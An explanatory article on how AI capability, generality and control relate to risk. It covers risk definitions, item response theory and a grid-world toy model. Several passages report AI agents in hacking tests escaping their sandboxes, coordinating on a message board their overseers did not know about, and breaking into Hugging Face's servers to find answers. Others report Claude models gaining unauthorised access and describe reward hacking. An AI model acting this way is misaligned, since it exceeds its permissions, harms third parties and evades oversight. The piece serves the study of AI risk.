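# How AI capability, generality and control relate to risk

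## Three properties often treated as one

Research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) covers both systems too weak for the work people give them and systems too strong for anyone to manage. Three properties recur in this research. Capability is the difficulty of the tasks a system can succeed at. Generality is how evenly it succeeds across different kinds of task. Control is used more loosely, and can mean how steady a system's own behaviour is, how much power the system has over its surroundings, or how far people can direct and stop it. A change in any of these properties can raise or lower risk, meaning the likelihood of bad outcomes combined with their severity, and the direction is sometimes unexpected.

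Two recent cases sit near opposite ends of the range. In July 2025 police arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, over bank thefts in Fargo, North Dakota. According to her lawsuit, as summarised in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), she had never been to North Dakota. An investigator in nearby West Fargo had run facial recognition software on a fake ID carried by the real suspect, and the software returned Lipps's social media photo as a possible lead. A Fargo detective requested a warrant even though the woman on the banks' surveillance footage had a different build, features and tattoos. Lipps spent more than five months in custody, part of it while Tennessee dealt with alleged probation violations from an unrelated matter. She was released on Christmas Eve after bank records placed her in Tennessee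 at the time of the thefts. Fargo's police chief apologised and said that his department had made mistakes, as MPR News (2026) reported, but the city is asking a federal judge to dismiss her $10 million claim, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

In the other case, in July 2026, models belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts other people's AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the break-in to an internal test of hacking skill. Each task asked a model to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and bring back a secret string. The models worked inside sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that restrict what their actions can affect. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved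 before the incident. Models that got stuck found a way onto the internet, left notes for one another, and went looking for the answers. Fortune (2026) reported that they picked Hugging Face because they assumed it held solutions they could copy. Most of them already had the right string by then, but they carried on because they had wrongly concluded that the grader also checked how they had found it, so the intrusion did not improve their scores.

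A more accurate face matcher would probably have spared Lipps. But more capable OpenAI models would have been very unlikely to spare Hugging Face, and less capable ones might well have spared it.

### How the debate divided

Writers on AI risk have mostly discussed cases like these in separate conversations. *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees* (Burden and Hernández-Orallo, 2020) identifies three of them. The first is about the difference between narrow AI, which does one task or type of task, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would handle the wide range of problems that humans do. The second is about the short-term hazards of limited systems and the long-term dangers of superintelligence, a system far better than humans at nearly everything. The third is about ways to limit systems, such as "boxing", which restricts a system's inputs and outputs, or penalties in training for actions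 that the system cannot undo.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, describe two camps in the debate over short-term and long-term AI issues. "Presentists" want attention on AI that exists or soon will, while "futurists" care most about radically transformative AI. Some presentists called the futurists' worries overblown and a distraction, and some futurists replied that the problems they worry about are far bigger than any nearer ones. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) treats this two-sided picture as a caricature. It also objects to the label "near-term", because bias and discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) points to a causal link between the two sets of problems. Surveillance, job automation and military uses are likely to grow more disruptive as AI becomes more capable, and the damage they do can leave a society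 less able to handle advanced systems later.

The camps also treat separate properties as if they came together. The near-term camp pictures AI as narrow, error-prone and confined to its job, while the long-term camp pictures it as general, brilliant and powerful. The Hugging Face break-in fits neither picture. The models had the modest goal of scoring well on a test, yet they were skilled enough to get through two companies' defences in pursuit of it.

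### The 2020 proposal

Burden and Hernández-Orallo's paper is part of a project at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), with funding from the Future of Life Institute. The project's main question, set out in CSER's *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*, is whether the ability to adapt to new situations, which makes people want general systems, also brings more risk. The project's example compares a translation program with a household assistant that takes on more and more daily chores. Its researchers also asked what the safe trade-offs are between a general system of limited capability and a less general one of higher capability. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, an earlier survey from the same group by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, catalogued design features relevant to safety, such as whether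 a system can modify itself, but did not fully consider performance, autonomy and generality.

Burden and Hernández-Orallo addressed part of that remainder in their position paper, which they presented at an AI safety workshop in New York in February 2020. The paper offers definitions, an argument and a toy example, but no tests on deployed systems.

Burden and Hernández-Orallo criticize the habit of speaking about a single "level" of intelligence, as if danger simply rose with it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, for instance, holds that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal. Burden and Hernández-Orallo object that nobody spells out what the level consists of, beyond the notion of "superhuman", so nobody can work out how a change in it affects the hazards. Eric Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute had already separated the capacity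 to learn from competence at a task. Burden and Hernández-Orallo go further and propose treating capability, generality and control as three quantities, each with its own measure, and studying how each one affects risk.

They press the point with two questions. Can a system be very capable but narrow? Plainly yes: a program can beat every human champion at Go and be useless for anything else. Can a system be very general and yet have little control over its environment? In 2020 this was closer to a thought experiment, since the paper could still describe AI systems as narrow. Now it describes an ordinary chatbot with no tools attached. Such a chatbot will take questions on tax law, cookery and chemistry, and all it can do in response is produce text. (Little power is not the same as none. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues imagine an automated philosopher whose only output is argument, and which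 could still talk a reader into self-harm.)

If both combinations exist, one number cannot describe them. But the three properties are not independent, as Burden and Hernández-Orallo make clear. More power over its surroundings gives a system new actions, which can make it more capable. A sufficiently capable system may also find weaknesses in its surroundings and gain power that way, as the models in the July 2026 test did.

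### Agents, rewards and affordances

A robot lawnmower is an agent, a system that takes in information and acts. The garden is its environment. Task difficulty is lower for a flat rectangle of grass than for a slope with flower beds and a sleeping cat. Many agents learn by reinforcement, in which a training procedure gives their behaviour a score, called the reward, and adjusts them towards behaviour that scores well.

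If the manufacturer rewards the mower for the weight of grass it collects, the mower might learn to tip out its bag and gather the same clippings again. Earning the reward in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking. OpenAI describes a real case from about a decade ago, in which an agent in a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. Reward hacking is one form of misalignment, the general term for behaviour or aims that differ from what the developers or users intended.

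An affordance is an action open to a system because of its tools, permissions and surroundings. The psychologist James Gibson introduced the idea in the study of perception to describe actions that arise from the relation between a creature and its environment. An open gate gives the mower an affordance without changing the mower. Propensity is how likely a system is to behave in a given way when it can.

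The difference between affordance and propensity matters in practice. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking exercises. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open, creating an unintended affordance. Anthropic then built a simulated version of one exercise and gave several models this same affordance, to which they responded with different propensities for harm. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models roughly 30%. It is uncertain how well these figures carry over to real settings, because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated.

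Finally, autonomy is how much a system does without human input or review. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents were highly autonomous. Each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, with no person intervening between actions.

### Three meanings of control

The same lawnmower can separate the senses of "control", because it is possible to change one and leave the others alone.

Agent control is how steady and deliberate a system's own behaviour is. Burden and Hernández-Orallo treat it as the opposite of variability. For example, some robot mowers wander until they bump into something and then turn at a random angle, while others follow planned stripes. Replacing a wandering mower with one that follows stripes increases only agent control if the garden, blade and stop button stay the same.

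Environmental control is how much power the system has over its surroundings. If the mower keeps its planned stripes and stop button but can also open the gate and run the sprinklers, it behaves as steadily as before but can affect more of its surroundings.

Human control is how far people can direct, correct or stop the system. Without its stop button and phone app, the mower would cut the same stripes with the same powers, but its owner could no longer stop it. In their survey, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues ask whether an operator can halt a system, modify it or update its goals while it runs, and whether the system cooperates when an intervention conflicts with its goal. A system can be both highly autonomous and under good human control, like a mower that works alone all afternoon but has a working stop button and someone close enough to press it.

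These senses of "control" are easy to mix up, and Burden and Hernández-Orallo do so in the 2020 paper. They write that risk may fall as a system's control over its environment rises, because the system then acts more deliberately and predictably, but that reason describes agent control. A paragraph later they warn that a system may have too much control over its environment and reduce the freedom of others in it. The two passages contradict each other if "control" has a single meaning, but are compatible, and both plausible, if it has two.

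Of the three properties, environmental control is the one for which the facts have changed most since 2021. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) could write that the harm AI did was limited to the power people put directly in its control. OpenAI's models have since gained some control over Hugging Face's servers without anyone giving it to them.

### Four claims about danger

Burden and Hernández-Orallo's discussion contains four claims about what makes a system dangerous.

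Low capability creates risk because a system that cannot do its job leaves the job undone or does it wrongly. The match that led police to Lipps is an example, although her complaint blames the officers who relied on the match at least as much as the software. Burden and Hernández-Orallo count such failures as "known unknowns" because people can at least anticipate the kind of failure that will occur.

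A system with limited generality can fail at tasks that look easy, so users can't be sure it will work for all easy tasks. ChatGPT Health, a medical advice tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, may be an example. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on 60 clinical scenarios, each under 16 conditions, and reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions as emergencies. But its advice was not urgent enough in 52% of emergency cases. In some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it recommended evaluation within a day or two. Ramaswamy said in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that the tool struggled where the danger was less obvious. If those cases are simply harder, the finding is about low capability rather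 than limited generality. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) objects that the test forced the tool to pick a lettered answer and forbade clarifying questions. Some of the measured failure may therefore come from removing an affordance that the tool has in a real conversation.

Weak agent control increases risk. If chance plays a large part in how an assistant handles easy tasks, it will sometimes fail at them, and its users cannot tell when. Stronger control reduces risk only if the system's goals match what people consider safe, because consistency does not help when a system consistently does the wrong thing.

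High capability also creates risk, although it solves the first problem. The more capable a system is, the harder it is to foresee which situations it will get into and what side effects it will cause, meaning changes to its surroundings that the task did not require. Burden and Hernández-Orallo connect these "unknown unknowns" to Vingean uncertainty, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. If a system is better than its makers in some domain, they cannot fully predict what it will do there, because if they could, they would be as good as it is. In late May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent posting to the improvised message board that the models later used in the Hugging Face break-in. When a security incident opened on 5 July, the leaders handling it did not know that the board existed.

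## What it means to call a system risky

All four claims use the word "risk", and specialists have struggled to agree on what it means. When the Society for Risk Analysis was new, it set up a committee to define the word. Kaplan (1997) recalls in *The Words of Risk Analysis* that the committee gave up after four years and suggested that each author choose a definition and explain it clearly.

Official texts on AI define risk in similar ways. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the definitions in the EU's AI Act, defines it as "the combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm" with "the severity of that harm". *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) framework for managing AI risk, describes it as a "composite measure of an event's probability of occurring" and of the "magnitude or degree of the consequences".

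*Risk management* (2018), standard 31000 of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines risk more broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect can be any departure from what people expected, good or bad, so a product that sells far better than planned counts too. NIST borrows from ISO and accepts that consequences can be positive, but when it discusses harm, it returns to likelihood and magnitude. ISO has marked its standard for revision, and NIST is updating its framework.

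The EU's narrower sense of "risk" is more useful for questions about dangerous systems. But "combination" leaves open how to combine likelihood and severity, which matters a lot.

### Three questions

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, break the idea into three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? A set of answers is a triplet, and the risk is the complete list of triplets:

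R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it does. In Kaplan's later example, the scenario is a fire or explosion, the probability is 0.01%, and the damage is $100,000, two injuries, some environmental problems and a loss of reputation.

Kaplan advises analysts to start by writing down the scenario in which everything goes to plan. In OpenAI's July 2026 test, the plan was for a model to exploit the software it had been given, inside its sandbox, and bring back the secret string. One way to depart from that plan is for a model to reach the internet. The likelihood of this depends on how often models try and how often they succeed, and the consequences include damage to companies that had no part in the test.

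The answers also depend on what the person giving them knows. Kaplan and Garrick mention a man in Los Angeles who would have said that reaching into his mailbox was perfectly safe, because he didn't know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in it. The leaders who handled OpenAI's July security incident without knowing about the agents' message board were in a similar position.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

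A hazard is a source of danger, and it can exist without much risk. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of the ocean, which is very risky to cross in a rowboat but much less so on the liner *Queen Elizabeth*, because the ship is a safeguard. Better safeguards can make a risk as small as we like, but never zero. Kaplan and Garrick also count awareness as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole around the corner is safer than one who doesn't.

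Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, add two more terms. Exposure is how far people, property or systems come into contact with a hazard, and vulnerability is how easily the hazard damages them. They write:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication sign only means that the factors interact. A chemical company can reduce the hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building its plant far from towns, and vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing.

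The hazard in ChatGPT Health is advice that underrates an emergency. Exposure grows with the number of people who ask it about their symptoms, and the most vulnerable are those who have nobody else to ask. OpenAI could therefore lower the risk without improving the model, for instance by limiting its advice on the conditions it handles worst.

This breakdown helps explain how a weak system can pose more risk than a strong one. A model that could design a dangerous virus is a severe hazard, but exposure is small if it runs on an offline computer with three trusted users. A mediocre triage tool is a milder hazard that might reach millions of people.

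Hendrycks and Mazeika also suggest dividing the result by the ability to cope, because people who lose control of a powerful AI system may have no way to recover. This reflects the importance of whether a disaster is permanent, but the equation can't compare risks when the ability to cope is zero, because a one-in-ten chance of disaster and a one-in-a-trillion chance both come out as infinite risk.

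### Two systems with the same average

The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an engineering textbook, calls the product an expected value, which engineers often express in euros per year.

Imagine two AI systems. People use System A 10 million times a year. It fails once in every 1,000 uses, and each failure costs $100:

10,000,000 × 1/1,000 × $100 = $1 million a year

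System B has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss:

1/1,000,000 × $1,000,000,000,000 = $1 million a year

The expected losses are identical, and almost nothing else is.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $1 million | $1 million |
| Loss in a typical year | $980,000 to $1,020,000 | Nothing |
| Largest single loss | $100 | $1 trillion |
| Chance of losing over $2 million in a year | Practically zero | One in a million |

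A's operator can budget $1 million a year and refund everyone who loses money. B's operator would have to save $1 million a year for a million years to cover the loss.

A's operator can also learn from experience. A fails about 190 times in its first week, which is enough to estimate the failure rate to within roughly 15% and to start fixing the causes. B will almost certainly run for a century without incident, but a system a hundred times as dangerous would also have a 99% chance of doing so. B's operator could hardly tell from its records which of the two systems it had, even though the more dangerous one has an expected loss of $100 million a year.

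Kaplan and Garrick object to multiplication for this kind of reason. They prefer to call risk "probability and consequence", because multiplying makes a rare disaster look the same as a frequent nuisance. They draw a curve instead of giving a single number, and the curve shows the probability that the damage will exceed each possible amount. A's curve stays near certainty up to about $1 million and then drops almost straight down. B's curve is flat at one in a million up to $1 trillion. The curves cross, so A is worse for anyone worried about losing $500,000 this year, and B is worse for anyone worried about losing $5 million.

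An analyst who still wants a single number for risk can give large losses extra weight, so that losing $1 trillion counts as more than ten billion times as bad as losing $100. Kaplan and Garrick show how to do this but warn that it discards a great deal of information. The choice of weights also determines which system looks riskier.

The figures for A are also only valid if its failures are independent, and software failures often aren't. If all of A's users share one model, a bad update could make every use fail at once. That would cost about $2.7 million in a day, more than A normally loses in two years.

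### Why rules treat catastrophe separately

A regulator who used only expected loss would treat A and B alike. Most regulators would be reluctant to do that, because nobody could compensate B's victims or improve B by waiting for it to fail. NIST's framework is mostly about prioritizing risks, but where catastrophic risks are present, it recommends that development and deployment stop safely until people can manage those risks.

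The argument is stronger if the loss is permanent. Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines". If p is the probability of success, the number of nines is

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

so 90% reliability is one nine and 99.99% is four. For many products, there is a point at which another nine is no longer worth the money. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that this does not hold for existential risks, which could permanently curtail humanity's potential, because such a failure is intolerable even once. If B's disaster were of that kind, moving from six nines a year to seven would extend the average wait for it from one million years to ten million.

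California has put figures on catastrophe. Its Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) was the first US law on the safety of "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced models, and it took effect in January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. (The law identifies frontier models by the computing power that went into their training.) The model must also do one of three things in the incident:

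- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The Hugging Face break-in resembles the unsupervised cyberattack on this list, though on a far smaller scale.

System A's ordinary failures could never meet the definition, because each causes $100 of damage. A failure of System B would exceed the financial limit a thousandfold. But the definition quantifies severity and not likelihood, so it is unclear whether a yearly chance of one in a million is "material".

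The figures are also a political choice. An earlier draft of the bill set the limit at 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The EU's AI Act has a related category, "systemic risk", with no figures. It covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models and that have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, rights or society. The risks must also be able to spread widely through the products built on those models. California's approach has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026).

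### Compared with what?

A risk estimate for an AI system also needs a baseline, such as what people did before the system arrived. NIST says this comparison is necessary for managing the risk of systems that replace or assist human work, but hard to make because AI systems do different tasks from people and do them differently.

Whether a system increases or reduces risk can depend on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a medical chatbot misses 5% of emergencies, people searching the web miss 15%, and nurses on a telephone line miss 2%. If 1,000 people with an emergency ask the chatbot, it misses 50 of the emergencies. If 600 of those people would otherwise have searched the web and 400 would have called a nurse, 98 emergencies would have been missed without the chatbot, so it reduces the number missed by 48. If only 100 would have searched the web and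 900 would have called a nurse, 33 would have been missed without it, so the chatbot increases the number missed by 17.

A system's risk can be compared with the risk without any AI, which suits a decision about whether to allow a whole technology, or with the risk from existing tools, which suits a decision about one more product.

Misuse risk is usually judged by what a model adds to the tools people already have, often called marginal risk. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives two examples from biology. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. (Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, this would mean about 54% of the AI group did.) In the other study, 153 people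 did practical work in a laboratory, and AI made no significant difference to whether they completed a multistage task. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones. But the two studies measured different outcomes, and a model can help a lot with writing instructions while adding little to people's ability to complete the laboratory work.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes such a baseline. It excludes risk from information that people can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general AI model). Without that condition, developers could compare each new model with their rivals' latest, and every release might add only a little risk while the total kept rising.

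Arguments for caution also depend on a baseline. Kaplan and Garrick discuss a critic who distrusted a famous study of nuclear reactor safety because no list of possible accidents could ever be complete. They agree that the list is incomplete, but reply that this is no argument against reactors in particular, because the list for any alternative would be incomplete too. They argue that a risk is acceptable only as part of the best available option, so even a small risk is unacceptable if the same benefit is available more safely.

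### Objections to the definition

**There is no frequency data for events that have never happened, such as a disaster caused by advanced AI.** Aven (2010), in *A holistic framework for conceptualising and describing risk*, reports Stirling's view that risk assessment is irrational and unscientific when knowledge of the probabilities and outcomes is weak.

Kaplan and Garrick reply that this confuses frequency with probability. A frequency is the result of repeated trials. They use "probability" to mean a degree of confidence, which people can have about a single event. To define it, they use a lottery in which someone is about to draw one of 1,000 numbered coupons. Saying that a horse has a probability of 0.632 of winning tomorrow means being as confident that it will win as that person is of drawing 632 or lower. They also add an "other" category to the list of scenarios, for everything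 nobody has thought of. Nothing in this category has happened yet, and they use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, to work out how reassuring that is.

A clean record is not very reassuring for AI. A simple version of the calculation starts by treating every possible yearly chance of disaster as equally likely. After n years without a disaster, the estimated chance for the next year is 1/(n + 2). That is 10% after eight years, and it would take almost a million years to reach System B's one in a million. With so little evidence, the estimate depends mostly on the starting assumption. Nuclear engineers can pool the records of similar plants, but AI developers release new models every few months, and a clean record for an old model is weak evidence about a more capable one.

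So the reply shows that a probability for an unprecedented event is meaningful, but not that anyone's figure is accurate. Kaplan and Garrick recommend reporting the uncertainty as well. An analyst might believe that B's yearly chance of disaster is somewhere between one in 10 million and one in 100,000, which puts the expected loss anywhere from $100,000 to $10 million. Aven defines risk as events, their consequences and the uncertainty about both. Governments still have to decide in the meantime. Singer and colleagues write that governments may entrench ineffective policies if they act early and may leave society exposed if they wait. SB 53 is partly an attempt to get more evidence by making companies disclose how they assess and manage the risks.

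**Severity covers harms that have no common unit.** Angela Lipps was wrongfully imprisoned for more than five months, while System A's users lose $100 each. There is no obvious way to decide how many $100 losses are as severe as her imprisonment.

The definition doesn't require an answer, because damage can be a list instead of a sum. Kaplan's list has separate entries for people, property, environment, wildlife and reputation. The laws also avoid converting one kind of harm into another. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" through four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. SB 53 sets separate limits for people and for money and doesn't convert between them, although it counts a serious injury the same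 as a death.

Separate lists of harms are adequate until someone has to choose between a system that causes more injuries and one that causes more wrongful arrests. That choice requires a judgement about which harm is worse, and using separate lists only keeps that judgement visible.

**Expected loss does not show who bears the harm.** System A causes $1 million in losses a year, $100 at a time. If ten people bore that $1 million instead, each would lose $100,000, but the expected loss would be the same. NIST warns that harms can affect groups differently and that the people harmed are not always users. Lipps, for example, never used the software that matched her photo.

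An analyst can deal with part of this by writing a separate list for each group. European lawmakers considered something similar in a draft of the AI Act, available from Digital Policy Alert, which defined a "significant risk" partly by its ability to affect one person, many people or a particular group. Article 3 of the adopted Act has no such definition.

Separate lists do not settle what is fair, though. Kaplan and Garrick tell a decision-maker to compare the costs, benefits and risks of each option, but their account of acceptable risk treats all three as falling on one person. When a police force uses face matching, it gets faster leads while somebody like Lipps bears the risk.

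### The narrower measure in the 2020 paper

Burden and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge that no way of quantifying risk is wholly satisfactory, so they start with a specific risk in a single environment, which they note can often be expressed as a probability or an expected penalty. In their toy example, the risk is the probability that an agent falls into a pit during one run. They then average that probability over many environments, weighting each by how often it occurs.

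In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, this keeps one scenario and its likelihood and drops the rest of the list. But the objection about missing data no longer applies, because anyone can run the agent 10,000 times and count the falls, then change its capability or steadiness and count again. Real incidents almost never allow such a clean comparison.

But this measure ignores severity, since every fall counts the same. It also leaves out any harm that the researchers did not specify in advance, which is a weakness because the paper associates high capability with "unknown unknowns". The averaging also brings back the problem with A and B. An agent with a 1% chance of falling in each of 100 equally common environments gets the same score as an agent that is safe in 99 of them and certain to fall in the last. Someone who knew which environment was dangerous could make the second agent safe by keeping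 it out of that environment, but the average doesn't reveal that such an environment exists.

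## How capability, generality and control can be measured

In the toy example, counting falls measures risk. Finding out what makes falls more common also requires measuring the agent's capability, generality and control. Burden and Hernández-Orallo derive capability and generality from the agent characteristic curve, a graph of success against difficulty, and base their measure of control on information theory.

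### From exam scores to a curve

A raw exam score depends on both the student and the exam. Someone who gets 80% on an easy paper may know less than someone who gets 50% on a hard one. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical methods for scoring tests, separates the two by giving each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) gives the simplest version, the Rasch model, in which only the gap between ability and difficulty matters:

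P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. If they are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The chance rises to 73% if ability is one unit higher than difficulty and falls to 27% if ability is one unit lower. Statisticians don't know θ or b beforehand, so they look for the values that best fit the whole table of right and wrong answers.

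The formula can produce two kinds of graph. Holding the question fixed and varying the test-taker's ability gives a rising curve that describes the question. Holding the test-taker fixed and varying the difficulty gives a curve that describes the test-taker and usually falls. This second graph is the agent characteristic curve. To draw one for an AI system, a researcher would:

1. choose a measure of difficulty and work out its value for every task
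2. group tasks of similar difficulty
3. run the system on the tasks and record its success rate in each group
4. plot the success rates against difficulty

IRT assumes a smooth, S-shaped curve and defines ability as the difficulty at which the success rate is 50%. The real curves of AI systems can be so jagged that they cross 50% several times, or never. Burden and Hernández-Orallo therefore define capability as the area under the curve. For a smooth curve that starts near 100%, this gives almost the same answer. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, write it as

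Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

where ψ(h) is the success rate at difficulty h. Capability therefore has the same units as difficulty.

An average success rate would be simpler, but it depends on which tasks are in the test. Suppose a program solves 60 out of 100 tasks, and someone adds 900 tasks that it can't solve. Its average drops from 60% to 6%, although the program hasn't changed. In the extreme case, the test includes every possible multiplication problem. There are infinitely many, and any real computer has enough time and memory to solve only a finite number of them, so the computer and a seven-year-old would both have a success rate of 0%.

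Adding unsolvable tasks doesn't change the area under the curve, because they only extend the curve to the right at a height of zero. Burden and Hernández-Orallo illustrate this with data from a simple learning agent, whose average score is 0.28 and whose capability, measured as the area, is 3.32. Adding more and more unsolvable tasks would bring the average towards zero without changing the capability.

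### Three agents with the same capability

Imagine a difficulty scale from 0 to 1, divided into five equal bands, and three agents with these success rates:

| Difficulty | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Agent C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each band is 0.2 wide, so A's capability is 0.2 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 0.6. B and C also have a capability of 0.6. On a test with 100 tasks in each band, all three would score 60%. If the hardest band had 1,600 tasks instead, A would score 15%, B 60% and C 90%, but their capabilities would still be 0.6.

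The agents are not equally safe to rely on. Users can rely on A for tasks up to a difficulty of 0.6, but not for harder ones. B fails at 40% of even the easiest tasks, and users can't tell from its curve which ones. C solves hard problems but fails at simple ones. Burden and Hernández-Orallo suggest that low unpredictability up to a known difficulty could define a "safe area" for a system. Of these three agents, only A has a safe area that starts with the easiest tasks.

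Generality is the property that distinguishes A from B. The 2020 paper measures it by the steepness of the curve, or some proxy for it. A steeper drop indicates more generality, even though a gradual decline sounds more versatile, because the comparison is between agents with similar areas under their curves. If two curves cover the same area, the one with the sharper drop has to start dropping later, so that agent stays reliable for longer.

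Steepness is hard to read off a jagged curve, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues replaced it in 2021. They measure how far a curve departs from a perfect step like A's, and call the result the spread:

S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh

M is larger when more of the agent's successes are on difficult tasks. Generality is 1/S, where S is the spread. For A, M is 0.18, so the spread is √(0.36 − 0.36) = 0 and generality is infinite. For B, M is 0.3 and the spread is √(0.6 − 0.36), or about 0.49. For C, M is 0.42 and the spread is about 0.69. A normalised version of generality runs from −1 to 1 and is 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C.

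Some real agents resemble C. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 23 mazes to 496 people, and about 13% of them had a normalised generality below 0, meaning that they did relatively badly on the easier mazes. In another test, people and computer programs had to continue or complete series of letters. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions were highly capable but less general than most of the humans. They could solve difficult series based on these progressions but failed at simple ones that followed a different pattern.

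### The grid world

Burden and Hernández-Orallo apply these definitions to a toy example set on a rectangular grid. An agent starts in one cell and can move up, down, left or right, one cell at a time. Reaching the goal earns a reward and ends the run. One or more other cells may be pits, and an agent that enters a pit stays there for the rest of the run. Every run has the same maximum number of steps. The positions of the agent, the goal and the pits vary randomly between environments.

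The difficulty of an environment is one minus the success rate of an agent that moves at random. If that agent reaches the goal in 30% of runs, the difficulty is 0.7. The same environment might be trivial for an agent that can see the goal and plan a route, but the random agent's success rate is a fixed standard that anyone can compute.

To see how the risk of falling into a pit relates to the other quantities, a researcher could build agents with different eyesight or different learning methods and compare their scores. Burden and Hernández-Orallo describe three agents:

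- one that solves every environment, which is very capable and very general
- one that succeeds only if the goal is nearby, which is general but not very capable
- one that succeeds only if the goal is in the upper half of the grid, perhaps because the goal was usually there during its training

The third agent would have a fairly flat curve, like B's, if upper-half goals were about equally common at every difficulty. So a flat curve could mean that an agent is unreliable everywhere, or that it is perfectly reliable on one kind of task and useless on another. Neither the curve nor the average risk of falling distinguishes between these cases.

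The choice of difficulty scale also gives the random walker a surprisingly high capability. By definition, it succeeds at a rate of 1 − h in environments of difficulty h. Its curve is a straight line from 1 down to 0, so its capability is 0.5 as long as there are environments at every level. A perfect agent scores 1. Agents A and B, at 0.6, would be only slightly more capable than the random walker. Burden and Hernández-Orallo expect the random walker to have low capability, which is right as long as readers know that low scores on this scale start at about 0.5.

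### Agent control in bits

To measure how steadily an agent behaves, Burden and Hernández-Orallo use entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. If pᵢ is the share of its time that an agent spends in cell i, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The entropy is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find out which cell the agent is in. If the agent spends equal time in every cell of a 16-cell grid, each question can rule out half of the remaining cells, so it takes four questions to find the agent. The entropy is then 4 bits, the maximum for this grid. If the agent divides its time equally between four cells on a path to the goal, two questions are enough, so the entropy is 2 bits.

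Agent control is the maximum entropy minus the agent's actual entropy:

c = H_max − H

The agent that covers the whole grid evenly therefore has 4 − 4 = 0 bits of control, and the agent that stays within four cells has 4 − 2 = 2 bits.

An agent that never moves would have an entropy of 0 and a perfect control score of 4 bits, even though it would never reach the goal. To avoid this, the final measure averages control only over environments in which the agent's chance of success is at least a threshold chosen by the researcher, such as 90%.

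Under this filter, if B's 60% success rate is pure luck in every environment, B never reaches 90% and has no control score. An agent that falls into a pit also fails to reach the goal, so a 90% threshold excludes every environment where the agent has more than a 10% chance of falling. The measure therefore leaves out the most dangerous environments, which is a problem for the paper's claim that more agent control lowers risk.

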